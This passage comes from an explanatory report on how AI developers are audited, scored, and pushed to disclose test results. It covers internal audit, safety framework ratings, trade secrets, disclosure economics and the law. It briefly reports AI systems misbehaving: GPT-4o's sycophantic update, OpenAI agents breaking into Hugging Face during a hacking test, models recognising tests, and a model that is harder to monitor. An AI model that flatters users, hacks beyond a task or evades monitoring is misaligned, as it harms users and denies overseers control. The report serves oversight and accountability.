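- The third line is internal audit, which examines how well everyone else is managing risk and is independent of management.

An engineer in the first line might report a 94% pass rate for the refund model. A risk specialist in the second line would ask whether the test tasks resemble real complaints. An internal auditor would ask whether the specialist raised that question before the release, who answered it, and whether anyone wrote the answer down. Because the auditor reports to the board, a manager keen to release the model couldn't quietly drop the auditor's findings.

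OpenAI and Anthropic both have people in the second line who also help make release decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group oversees how the company follows its framework and recommends releases. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases and receives complaints about compliance. Neither could serve as an internal auditor, because auditors shouldn't check decisions they took part in. Anthropic's yearly outside review is closer to an audit, but it covers only procedure.

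Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff let the hacking test continue despite an alert. An internal auditor who had asked earlier in the year who could halt a test, and how alerts reached that person, might have found the weakness. But auditors work from a plan that the board approves, and that plan might not have included hacking tests.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) set out the decisions a developer would face in creating one. They note that outside checks mostly cover narrow technical matters, such as a model's hacking ability or the company's information security. They found little evidence that anyone checks a developer's governance as a whole or its compliance with its own safety framework. Internal auditors could examine the model, the systems around it, or the company's governance, and the paper rates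 each option.

| What auditors examine | A question they might ask | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests for dangerous abilities reflect how it really behaves? | Fast | High | High |
| The systems around it | Do logging and access controls work in live use? | At a medium pace | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Do warnings reach someone with the power to stop a release? | Slowly | Low | Low |

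The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible because a new way to get past a model's refusals can make last month's audit obsolete, while a company seldom reorganises its board. Gomez and colleagues see most value in combining the three, since auditors of one part may catch a failure in another, though this is also the most expensive option.

The paper favours a chief audit executive on the developer's payroll who brings in outside specialists. The company could then restrict its most sensitive files to employees and still get some credibility from the outsiders. It could also have auditors read documents in a secure room, or limit how long their access lasts. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, which means an annual audit would miss about three releases between visits. It therefore recommends different schedules for different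 subjects.

The main benefit of internal auditors is that they should see more than outside evaluators do, and for longer. They also give the board a source of information other than management. Both may help developers meet their obligations. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must assign responsibility for giving the board assurance about how they manage systemic risk, and the White House accord sets deadlines for internal teams and board reviews.

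Internal audits also have drawbacks. Every auditor with access to code and logs could leak them. Audits take time from the people preparing releases, and few auditors know much about the most advanced models. Auditors also find it hard to stay independent at a young company whose founders still run it. Gomez and colleagues draw on auditing standards and earlier research rather than a trial at a developer, so the benefits are still unproven. Internal auditors write their reports for the board, so the retailer would probably learn that they exist but not what they found.

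### SaferAI's scores

Outsiders can at least judge what developers publish about their governance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did this for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they marked twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 marks, so readers can see where they disagree.

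Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance alone was 20%. Most companies scored zero on whether they had an executive dedicated to risk. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on whether they involved internal audit.

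Stelling and colleagues also calculated that an imaginary company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. Its lead over the median is largest on governance, at 55 percentage points. One explanation they offer is that developers can copy good governance from other industries, whereas some of the methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. If so, most developers could improve their governance commitments fairly quickly, without waiting for new research.

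A score based on published text can't show what a company does in practice, as the paper acknowledges. Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company are publicly traded, and internal audit is standard at such companies, so any zeros they received may only mean that their frameworks don't mention their auditors. Another company could score well for a procedure that its managers ignore. Companies also earn points for making a commitment regardless of its quality, and scorers might disagree about phrases such as "as appropriate".

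SaferAI was to some extent grading companies against its own standard, since its criteria build on an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this one. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. The ranking may also be less useful to a retailer, because SaferAI designed its criteria around catastrophic risk, and a business customer may worry more about the insecure code that Cohere's framework covers than about biological weapons.

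### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* on April 15, 2025. Nine days later it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It soon had to withdraw the update because it made the model sycophantic. The model told people what they wanted to hear, a fault unrelated to weapons or hacking. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

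The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful on their own. One was a new training signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who had used the model by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Their complaints were mostly about tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the update on the strength of the test and trial results, despite the testers' concerns, and has since called this "the wrong call".

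The update reached users on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

OpenAI trusted its data over its testers, but the model's flattery probably improved the user ratings, because people often like being flattered. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. With Mythos 5, Anthropic also picked the model that people enjoyed using, and regretted it too.

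OpenAI said afterwards that it would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and that problems with reliability, deception or personality could block a release even if the metrics were good. This should give testers' doubts more weight, although OpenAI's own managers still decide. These decisions matter to retailers because a refund agent that is too eager to please might approve a refund because the customer is angry, and it would still get high customer satisfaction scores.

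### A delay and a resignation

Developers also decide for themselves when to delay a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

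Outsiders have little to compare these decisions with. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Otherwise it can choose whether to pause and, presumably, when to resume. OpenAI's pause in August was easier to judge from outside because OpenAI had a written rule about Critical models.

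Anthropic probably gives something up by delaying like this, which is some evidence that the company is serious. The effect on overall risk may be small. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) models the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. To verify the delay, someone would need Anthropic's earlier schedule, to confirm that the training run had been due to start, and records of what the company did with the extra time.

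Employees can see much of this, and some have left unhappy. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson was well placed to compare the published reports with what happened inside the company, but "broken" is too general to verify, and one resignation doesn't show how many colleagues agree. OpenAI's reply is easier to check. The company did slow down in August, though only after its models had attacked another company.

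OpenAI has better evidence in its own files. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees, but not customers, have the right to request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. OpenAI could publish how often leadership has rejected the group's advice and how often the board has reversed leadership's decisions. Customers would then learn whether anyone in the process ever stops a release, and OpenAI would not have to reveal anything about how its models work.

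## Why developers keep their testing practices private

Suppose a retailer asks a developer for the internal test report on a new refund model. The report might contain training methods that a rival could copy, attacks that got past the filters, test questions still in use, other customers' complaints, details of software licensed from a testing company, and legal advice. The developer has a reason to withhold each of these, but no single reason applies to the whole report.

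| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What the developer could still release |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Training methods, data sources, the design of monitoring tools | Number of tasks, pass rate, test date, model version |
| Help to attackers | Attacks that still work, the exact rules of a filter | Number of attempts, share that succeeded, whether the weakness remains |
| Spoiled tests | Questions and answers still in use | Topics, sample size, scoring rules, retired questions |
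| Personal and customer data | Conversations, names, complaint files | Counts and rates across many customers |
| Tests licensed from others | Questions and software that belong to someone else | The test's name and owner, and usually the score |
| Legal exposure | Lawyers' advice | The facts behind the advice |

The retailer could learn a lot from the right-hand column. If it knows that the model passed 470 of 500 tasks, it can calculate the two-point margin of error without seeing any of the questions. It would still need to read some of them to judge whether they resemble its customers' complaints.

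### Trade secrets

The main US federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects almost any business or technical information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The owner can sue someone who steals the secret or reveals it in breach of a duty of confidence, but not someone who works it out independently or by studying the product.

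A method for training a model with half the usual computing power would easily qualify as a trade secret. A record of failed methods might too, since a rival could use it to avoid the same expensive mistakes. The refund model's pass rate is a weaker candidate, and marking it confidential doesn't make it a trade secret. Once the model is on sale, any customer can write 500 questions and measure something similar. A low score might lose the developer sales, but that is different from giving a rival information it can use.

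Trade secret law doesn't require absolute secrecy, so a company can share a secret with its own engineers. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that owners lose their rights in a trade secret if they disclose it to people with no obligation to keep it confidential. A confidentiality agreement creates that obligation and helps to show that the owner took reasonable measures to protect the secret. A developer can therefore let an outside evaluator read its training records under such an agreement and keep its legal protection, especially if it also limits copies and logs who has seen them.

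If an evaluator breaks a confidentiality agreement and leaks a developer's testing method, the developer can sue, but it can't regain its commercial advantage once rivals have read the method. A small non-profit evaluator could never pay for the loss. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to competitors.

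Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential, but point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers, and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. For the most sensitive files, they suggest giving access to only part of an audit team, on the developer's premises and under a stricter agreement.

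The comparison with financial auditors is imperfect because a client's ledgers are of limited use to a competitor. A good training idea could be more useful, and may be short enough for an evaluator to remember without copying any files. Employees could also take such ideas to a competitor. California law voids most agreements that would stop them from joining one, and Anthropic already shares its full risk reports widely among its staff. A few evaluators would probably add little to the existing risk of leaks, although those who visit several developers need closer control than those who visit one.

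### Attackers and spoiled tests

If a developer publishes a prompt that reliably gets past its filters, anyone can use it. Security researchers have a similar problem with software flaws, so they usually give the company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days. Developers of AI models may reasonably want longer, because a blocked prompt may work again after slight rewording, or work on another company's model.

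Publishing how often attacks succeed is much safer. Suppose testers got past a filter in 40 of 1,000 attempts. An attacker who reads this learns that the filter sometimes fails, which most would assume anyway. A breakdown by topic is a little riskier because it could reveal the weakest filter. The developer could publish the overall rate immediately and hold back the breakdown until it has improved the weak spots.

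Developers also need to keep test questions, answer keys and scoring software out of future training data. Even a detailed description of a test could help a later model recognise it, so developers have some reason to withhold that too. This reason doesn't apply to the sample size or the error rate, since a model can't use either to cheat.

A developer can also publish some of the test questions and replace them with new ones. If someone independent picked 25 of the 500 refund questions at random, the retailer could compare them with its own complaints. Suppose none of the 25 involved a customer who had changed their mind. By the 3/*n* rule for samples with no cases, such questions probably make up less than about 12% of the test (3/25). A retailer that gets many of these complaints would then know that the 94% pass rate is weak evidence of how well the model handles them. The calculation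 wouldn't work if the developer had picked the questions itself.

### Other people's data and tests

Real customer complaints are good material for testing an AI refund agent, but they contain names, addresses and order histories. A developer that published them could break privacy law and its contracts with customers. Deleting the names may not be enough if a complaint describes an unusual purchase in a small town. Publishing only totals across thousands of customers is much less likely to identify anyone.

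The retailer also benefits from this secrecy, because the same files may contain its own complaints, which it wouldn't want a competitor to read. But other people's privacy is a poor reason to refuse to give the retailer records of its own agent's mistakes. The developer would at most have to remove details about its internal systems from them.

Developers also use tests that belong to other organisations, and the licence may forbid them to publish the questions. They can still ask in advance for a licence that lets them publish the score, the sample size and the method.

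Contracts can also hide facts unrelated to the test questions. Epoch AI, a research group, built FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems and solutions. In January 2025, Epoch AI explained that its contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's strikingly high score on the test. Anyone interpreting the score needed to know about this connection, and Epoch AI could have disclosed it without revealing any of the problems.

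### Legal exposure

A written record that the refund agent overpays customers could help someone sue the developer. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so even an internal report may end up in court. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold communications with its lawyers that were made to get legal advice, but the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that it doesn't protect the underlying facts. A developer can withhold a lawyer's letter about what a 6% failure rate means for its liability, but mentioning the failure rate in the letter doesn't make the rate privileged.

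Publishing also carries legal risks. A misleading claim about a product can break consumer protection or securities law, so a cautious lawyer may prefer "we test extensively" to a number that could turn out to be wrong. These risks grow after an incident. In a September 9 letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote that the agents' break-ins "could be considered a federal crime".

Legal exposure deserves less weight than the other reasons. Withholding a working attack protects the public, and withholding complaint files protects customers, but withholding evidence of a fault mainly protects the developer. Legal exposure is also greatest when the record shows that the product has harmed someone, which is when customers most need to see it. The one good argument on the developer's side is that staff may test less or write less down if every honest test report can be used in a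 lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, designed to avoid a gap in liability.

A developer can have several reasons to keep the same file private. On August 10, 2026, US Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI about its security incidents and asked for the logs. OpenAI replied on August 31 by referring him to its technical presentation, its blog post, and the work by METR and Redwood Research. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office called this insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs. Logs like these probably contain working attack methods, details of OpenAI's internal network, data from Hugging Face, and material that could be used in a lawsuit, which are good reasons not to publish them in full. But those reasons don't rule out releasing a redacted version, which would let outsiders check OpenAI's chronology.

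### What silence tells a buyer

Even if a developer has good reasons for withholding a result, the buyer has to decide how to interpret its silence. The economists Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed why buyers may take silence as a bad sign.

In a simple model, many firms range evenly in quality from 0 to 1. Each firm knows its own quality, buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and buyers can trust anything a firm discloses. If every firm stays silent, buyers expect average quality and pay 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 would earn more by disclosing. Once those firms have disclosed, buyers know that the silent ones lie between 0 and 0.5, so they pay only 0.25. Now the firms above 0.25 want to disclose, and this process, which economists call unravelling,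 continues until only the very worst firm has no reason to.

*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) and *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) added a cost of disclosure, *c*. For an AI developer, *c* would include the staff time to prepare a report and any business it loses because a rival learns something useful. Suppose firms below some quality *t* stay silent. Buyers expect a silent firm to have quality *t*/2, halfway between 0 and *t*, and pay that much. A firm exactly at *t* must earn the same amount whether it discloses and earns *t* − *c* or stays silent and earns *t*/2. This gives *t* = 2*c*, so firms below 2*c* stay silent, as long as *c* is no more than 0.5.

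| Cost *c* | Firms that stay silent | Price buyers pay a silent firm | What a firm of quality 0.5 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 0 | Discloses and keeps 0.5 |
| 0.1 | Those below 0.2 | 0.1 | Discloses and keeps 0.4 |
| 0.3 | Those below 0.6 | 0.3 | Stays silent and gets 0.3, because disclosing would leave it with 0.2 |
| 0.5 or more | Practically all | 0.5 | Stays silent and gets 0.5 |

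When the cost of disclosure, *c*, is 0.1, only the worst fifth of firms stay silent, so a buyer should be suspicious of silence. When *c* is 0.3, three fifths of firms stay silent. As a group they are still worse than average, but buyers can't tell a silent firm with quality 0.55 from one with quality 0.05. A developer that says disclosure would be very costly therefore gives buyers a reason not to read much into its silence. A confidential audit could reduce the cost, because the developer would show its secrets only to the auditor and publish only the conclusion. If that brought *c* down from 0.3 to 0.1, the share of silent firms would fall from 60% to 20%.

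This only works if buyers can check the claims. If they can't, every firm could announce a quality of 1, so buyers would learn nothing and go back to paying 0.5 for everything. Good firms would earn no more than bad ones and have little reason to spend money on improving quality. Firms that need more than 0.5 to cover their costs would leave the market. More disclosure wouldn't help, because a bad firm could publish a report as impressive as a good firm's.

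Penalties for lying can help if someone catches enough of the lies. If a report costs 0.1 (*c* = 0.1) and silent firms earn 0.1, a bad firm that falsely claimed a quality of 1 would collect 1, spend 0.1 on the report, and end up 0.8 better off than if it had stayed silent. If one lie in ten came to light, the penalty would have to exceed 8, or eight times the price of a perfect product, to make lying unprofitable. If half came to light, a penalty above 1.6 would be enough, so better checking can reduce the need for very large fines.

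Silence is also harder to interpret when some firms never ran the test. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) analyses this problem. Suppose disclosure is free, but half of the firms have no results and buyers can't tell which half. A firm with bad results can then stay silent and be mistaken for an untested one. The price *t* of a silent firm is the average over the untested firms and the tested firms below *t*, which gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, or *t* ≈ 0.41. Every tested firm below 0.41 stays silent even though disclosure is free. The retailer can make bad results harder to conceal by asking which tests the developer ran before asking for any scores. A developer that says it never ran a test is making a specific claim, which an auditor could check against the logs.

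The model is a simplification, because AI models don't have a single level of quality and developers may not know how good their own models are. Disclosure also harms some developers more than others. The developer with the best training method may have the most to lose by describing it, so its silence about the method may not be a sign of a bad product. Disclosing the number of refund tasks in a test does a developer almost no harm, so the retailer should be more suspicious if a developer has that figure and won't share it.

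### When the secret is also evidence of risk

Developers can't always separate their secrets from the evidence, although the table at the start of this section is based on the assumption that they can. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the developers told Reuters that what the developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

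OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's flattery and Anthropic's explanation of Mythos 5's recklessness both involved training methods. An outsider who knew only the test scores couldn't have found either cause. Both companies published these details voluntarily, and neither seems to have suffered much for it. But they described the methods in general terms and chose what to include, so the two cases don't show that a developer could safely publish its newest methods in full.

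OpenAI's Astra is a harder case. On September 1, The Information reported on a secret technique behind the model and on concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor it. If a technique makes a model more capable but its reasoning harder to follow, the retailer might not care how the technique works, but someone judging the risk of sabotage would need to know. If the developer removed the technique from a report, readers would not learn why the monitoring might fail.

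A developer in this position has a good case against publishing the technique, but a much weaker one against showing it to a qualified reader under a confidentiality agreement. The reader could plant violations in test runs, count how many the monitor caught with and without the technique, and publish the two rates without describing the technique. This only works if the reader can see enough of the evidence and can publish an unfavourable result. Senator Blumenthal's office said that new reporting and research suggested OpenAI may have limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have sought significant control over what evaluators may publish. If a developer can strike out any passage it calls a trade secret, people reading the published version can't tell whether it removed details of the technique or a bad result.

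What customers need to know about ordinary performance overlaps much less with what developers want to keep secret. A rival can't reconstruct a training method from how often a retailer's AI agent sends refunds to the wrong card. The explanation for a high error rate might involve a secret, but the retailer needs only the rate to decide how much human checking to do.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

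On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team. The company accused them of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a summary of the Journal's account (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The dispute raised the question of what employees may tell an outside evaluator.

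*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of the three people fired, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

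On October 8 the three dismissed employees published a four-page letter to OpenAI. They denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR and denied being the source of The Information's story about monitoring Astra. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They also said that the abruptness of the dismissals was discouraging other employees from speaking up.

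Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department hadn't. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

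OpenAI rejected this the next day. It said an investigation had found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. OpenAI said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It also praised the researchers' contributions and agreed with them that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to commit to keeping advanced models monitorable. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations, but it didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

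Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence who is right. OpenAI hasn't published the specific violations, and the researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct favourably. Both sides could be partly correct. METR could have been entitled to receive a document under its agreement with OpenAI while Korbak still needed a manager's approval to send it. To judge this, an outsider would need to see the agreement, the company's rules on sharing information, the messages, and the findings of the investigation. Privacy and the risk of a lawsuit give OpenAI some reason to withhold these, but withholding them also makes its account harder to believe.

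US trade secret law gives employees in this position limited help. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. That protection doesn't cover disclosures to METR, which is neither. None of these reports says that OpenAI has accused the three of stealing trade secrets, but an employee deciding what to tell an evaluator would have to consider the possibility of such an accusation.

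Whatever OpenAI's reasons, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Evaluators depend on staff to explain which records exist and what they mean, and a nervous employee may answer only the exact question asked. AFP reports that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and planned to announce details within weeks. Clear rules in those contracts about what staff may share, and who must approve it, would protect OpenAI's secrets and the employees who talk to the assessors.

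## What developers publish, and what the law makes them disclose

The fullest public account of how a developer tested a model is usually the model's system card. Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily, but since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish some of the same information. Other evidence goes only to regulators, who mostly have to keep it confidential.

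### OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the model whose hacking ability led OpenAI to pause some of its work in August 2026. OpenAI published a system card for Astra and a shorter safety overview with the main findings. Both compare Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can see whether the results got better or worse.

In the overview, OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than Sol to difficult requests, some from real use and others from people trying to make the model misbehave. OpenAI calls the result a "Pareto improvement", meaning that Astra did better on unsafe requests without refusing more harmless ones. A retailer would care about both, since an agent that refuses too many harmless requests also serves customers poorly.

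OpenAI doesn't give a sample size for this finding and refers readers to the full card for more detail. Without the sample size, a retailer can't work out the margin of error or tell whether a small improvement is just chance.

OpenAI chose challenging requests for this test, so the results are a reasonable guide to which model copes better under pressure, but not to how often either fails with ordinary customers. The retailer can't estimate its monthly failures by multiplying the test's failure rate by its number of complaints. OpenAI also explains in the card how its alignment tests relate to Astra's training, and how the results are limited by evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Readers who know this may have happened can treat a good score with some caution. To decide how much, they would need to know how often the model recognised a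 test and whether it behaved differently when it did.

The card includes at least one unfavourable finding, which is that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. This means it is harder to detect misbehaviour by watching Astra's reasoning and actions. OpenAI had little commercial reason to announce this, which makes the finding more believable, although The Information's September 1 report also described concerns about monitoring Astra.

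OpenAI now monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. This should cover a retailer's refund agent, since it uses tools. But a monitor designed to detect a model working against its instructions may miss one that has misread the returns policy. The retailer would want to know how many real problems the monitor misses, and whether OpenAI would tell customers when their agents trigger it.

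Readers also have to check which product a result applies to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra protections that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A hacking score for Mythos 5.1 is therefore weak evidence of what somebody could do with Fable 5.1, the version a retailer would probably buy.

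System cards can also contain outsiders' work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's detailed commentary, discusses Anthropic's November card for the next versions. Judging by the table of contents in the commentary, the card includes a report by METR on Mythos 5.2's capabilities. Such a report gives readers an outside view, but they also need to know how long METR had, what access it had, and whether Anthropic could change the text. Mowshowitz describes the card's section on alignment risk as a "delta", an update that covers changes since an earlier report, so a reader needs both documents. He also devotes a section to his objections to how Anthropic treats one risk from autonomous models. A detailed card lets critics challenge the developer's reasoning without seeing confidential data.

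*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) offers a more systematic way to read such documents, by scoring a public safety claim from 0 to 4 in eight categories. It gives the most weight to safeguards and the risk that remains after them. Samadi applies this method to a promise in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. For each major release, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its results for each dangerous ability, and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact or summarise these to protect intellectual property or safety.

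The promise gets 3 out of 4 for scope, because OpenAI largely decides which releases are major. It gets 2 out of 4 for evidence about capabilities, because OpenAI promises results without saying how it will obtain them. Across the first five categories, which run from scope to safeguards, it scores 38.5 out of 66. These scores are one researcher's judgements, and another reader might mark differently. Samadi's more useful suggestion is to report confidence in the evidence separately from the quality of the document, since a clear card can still rest on tests that nobody outside the company can inspect.

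### How much companies disclose

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is one of two projects that compare disclosure across companies. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes it and has scored developers on 100 indicators since 2023. In the latest edition, from December 2025, thirteen companies averaged 40 out of 100, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The average was 58 the year before.

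Part of that fall may reflect stricter scoring. The Stanford team added indicators and made several existing ones harder to meet, so a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points. The team also scored four companies for the first time.

Scores ranged from 14, for xAI and Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, a longer version of the same article, reports that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks, or how they reduce those risks. It concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on incentives common to the industry. IBM's score supports this, though IBM also sells mostly to other businesses, which may be more willing than consumers to pay for documentation.

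Seven of the companies submitted their own reports, and the Stanford team prepared the other six, including Anthropic's, according to Stanford CRFM's collection of the reports. A company that writes its own report can add information it had never published, so the scores may partly measure willingness to take part. The models are also old now. The team assessed OpenAI on o3 and Anthropic on Claude 4, so the scores don't measure how good the cards for Astra or Fable 5.2 are. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the scores, discloses that one of its researchers started a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finished the scores by then, and another member reviewed his contributions.

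The more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. It covers nine companies, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, based on 37 indicators. The grades use the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

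| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

Every company's grade for sharing information was at least as high as its overall grade. The three leaders in particular seem better at describing their safety work than at convincing the reviewers that it is adequate. A retailer that reads a thorough system card might easily mistake good documentation for a sign of a safe model.

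The information-sharing grade measures more than disclosure, however. One of its ten indicators is whether the company took part in the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. A company could publish every test result and still lose credit for disagreeing with the institute about superintelligence. The reviewers also choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or whether it is the average of an A and an F. Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, published their reasoning for every mark they gave to safety frameworks.

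The evidence also ends before the attack on Hugging Face became public in July. OpenAI ranks highest for risk assessment, partly because of its broad set of tests, but the attack started in one of those tests. The reviewers might grade OpenAI differently today.

Neither index is much help in choosing a refund agent, because neither measures whether a company publishes how often its model gets everyday business tasks wrong. The Future of Life Institute's index does include some standard safety benchmarks.

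### Who receives what under the law

Two of the four most relevant laws were in force at the start of December 2026. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2, 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

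The table covers the EU and California. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, regulates these models in the EU. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency.

| Evidence | The public | A business building on the model | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, with redactions (California) | The same | An unredacted copy, from developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice |
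| Results of severe-risk tests | A summary (California) | The same | Methods and results (EU) |
| Risks from the developer's own use of its models | No results | No results | Summaries, usually every three months (California) |
| Serious incidents | Anonymous yearly totals, from 2027 (California) | The same | A report on each incident (EU and California) |
| Training data | A general summary (EU) | Types, sources and preparation (EU) | The same, plus amounts and methods of selection (EU) |
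| Computing power and energy used in training | Nothing | Nothing | Both (EU) |
| Accuracy in ordinary work | Nothing specific | Enough to understand the model's limits, but no set figures (EU) | Evaluation results, on request (EU) |

Customers learn least about incidents. Suppose a developer that supplies a retailer reports a critical safety incident to California in March 2027. The state agency gets the report within 15 days, but the retailer has to wait for the next annual report, due in January 2028. That report will contain only combined figures without company names, so the retailer won't know whether its supplier was involved.

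The AI Office can ask to see how a developer tested its model and what the results were, while the retailer sees only what the developer chose to put in its system card. Regulators can act on what they learn, but one that finds a weakness in a refund agent has no general duty to warn the shops that use it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to prepare one set of documents for the AI Office and national authorities, and another for businesses that build AI systems on their models. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the documents for regulators, and Annex XII lists the minimum contents of those for businesses.

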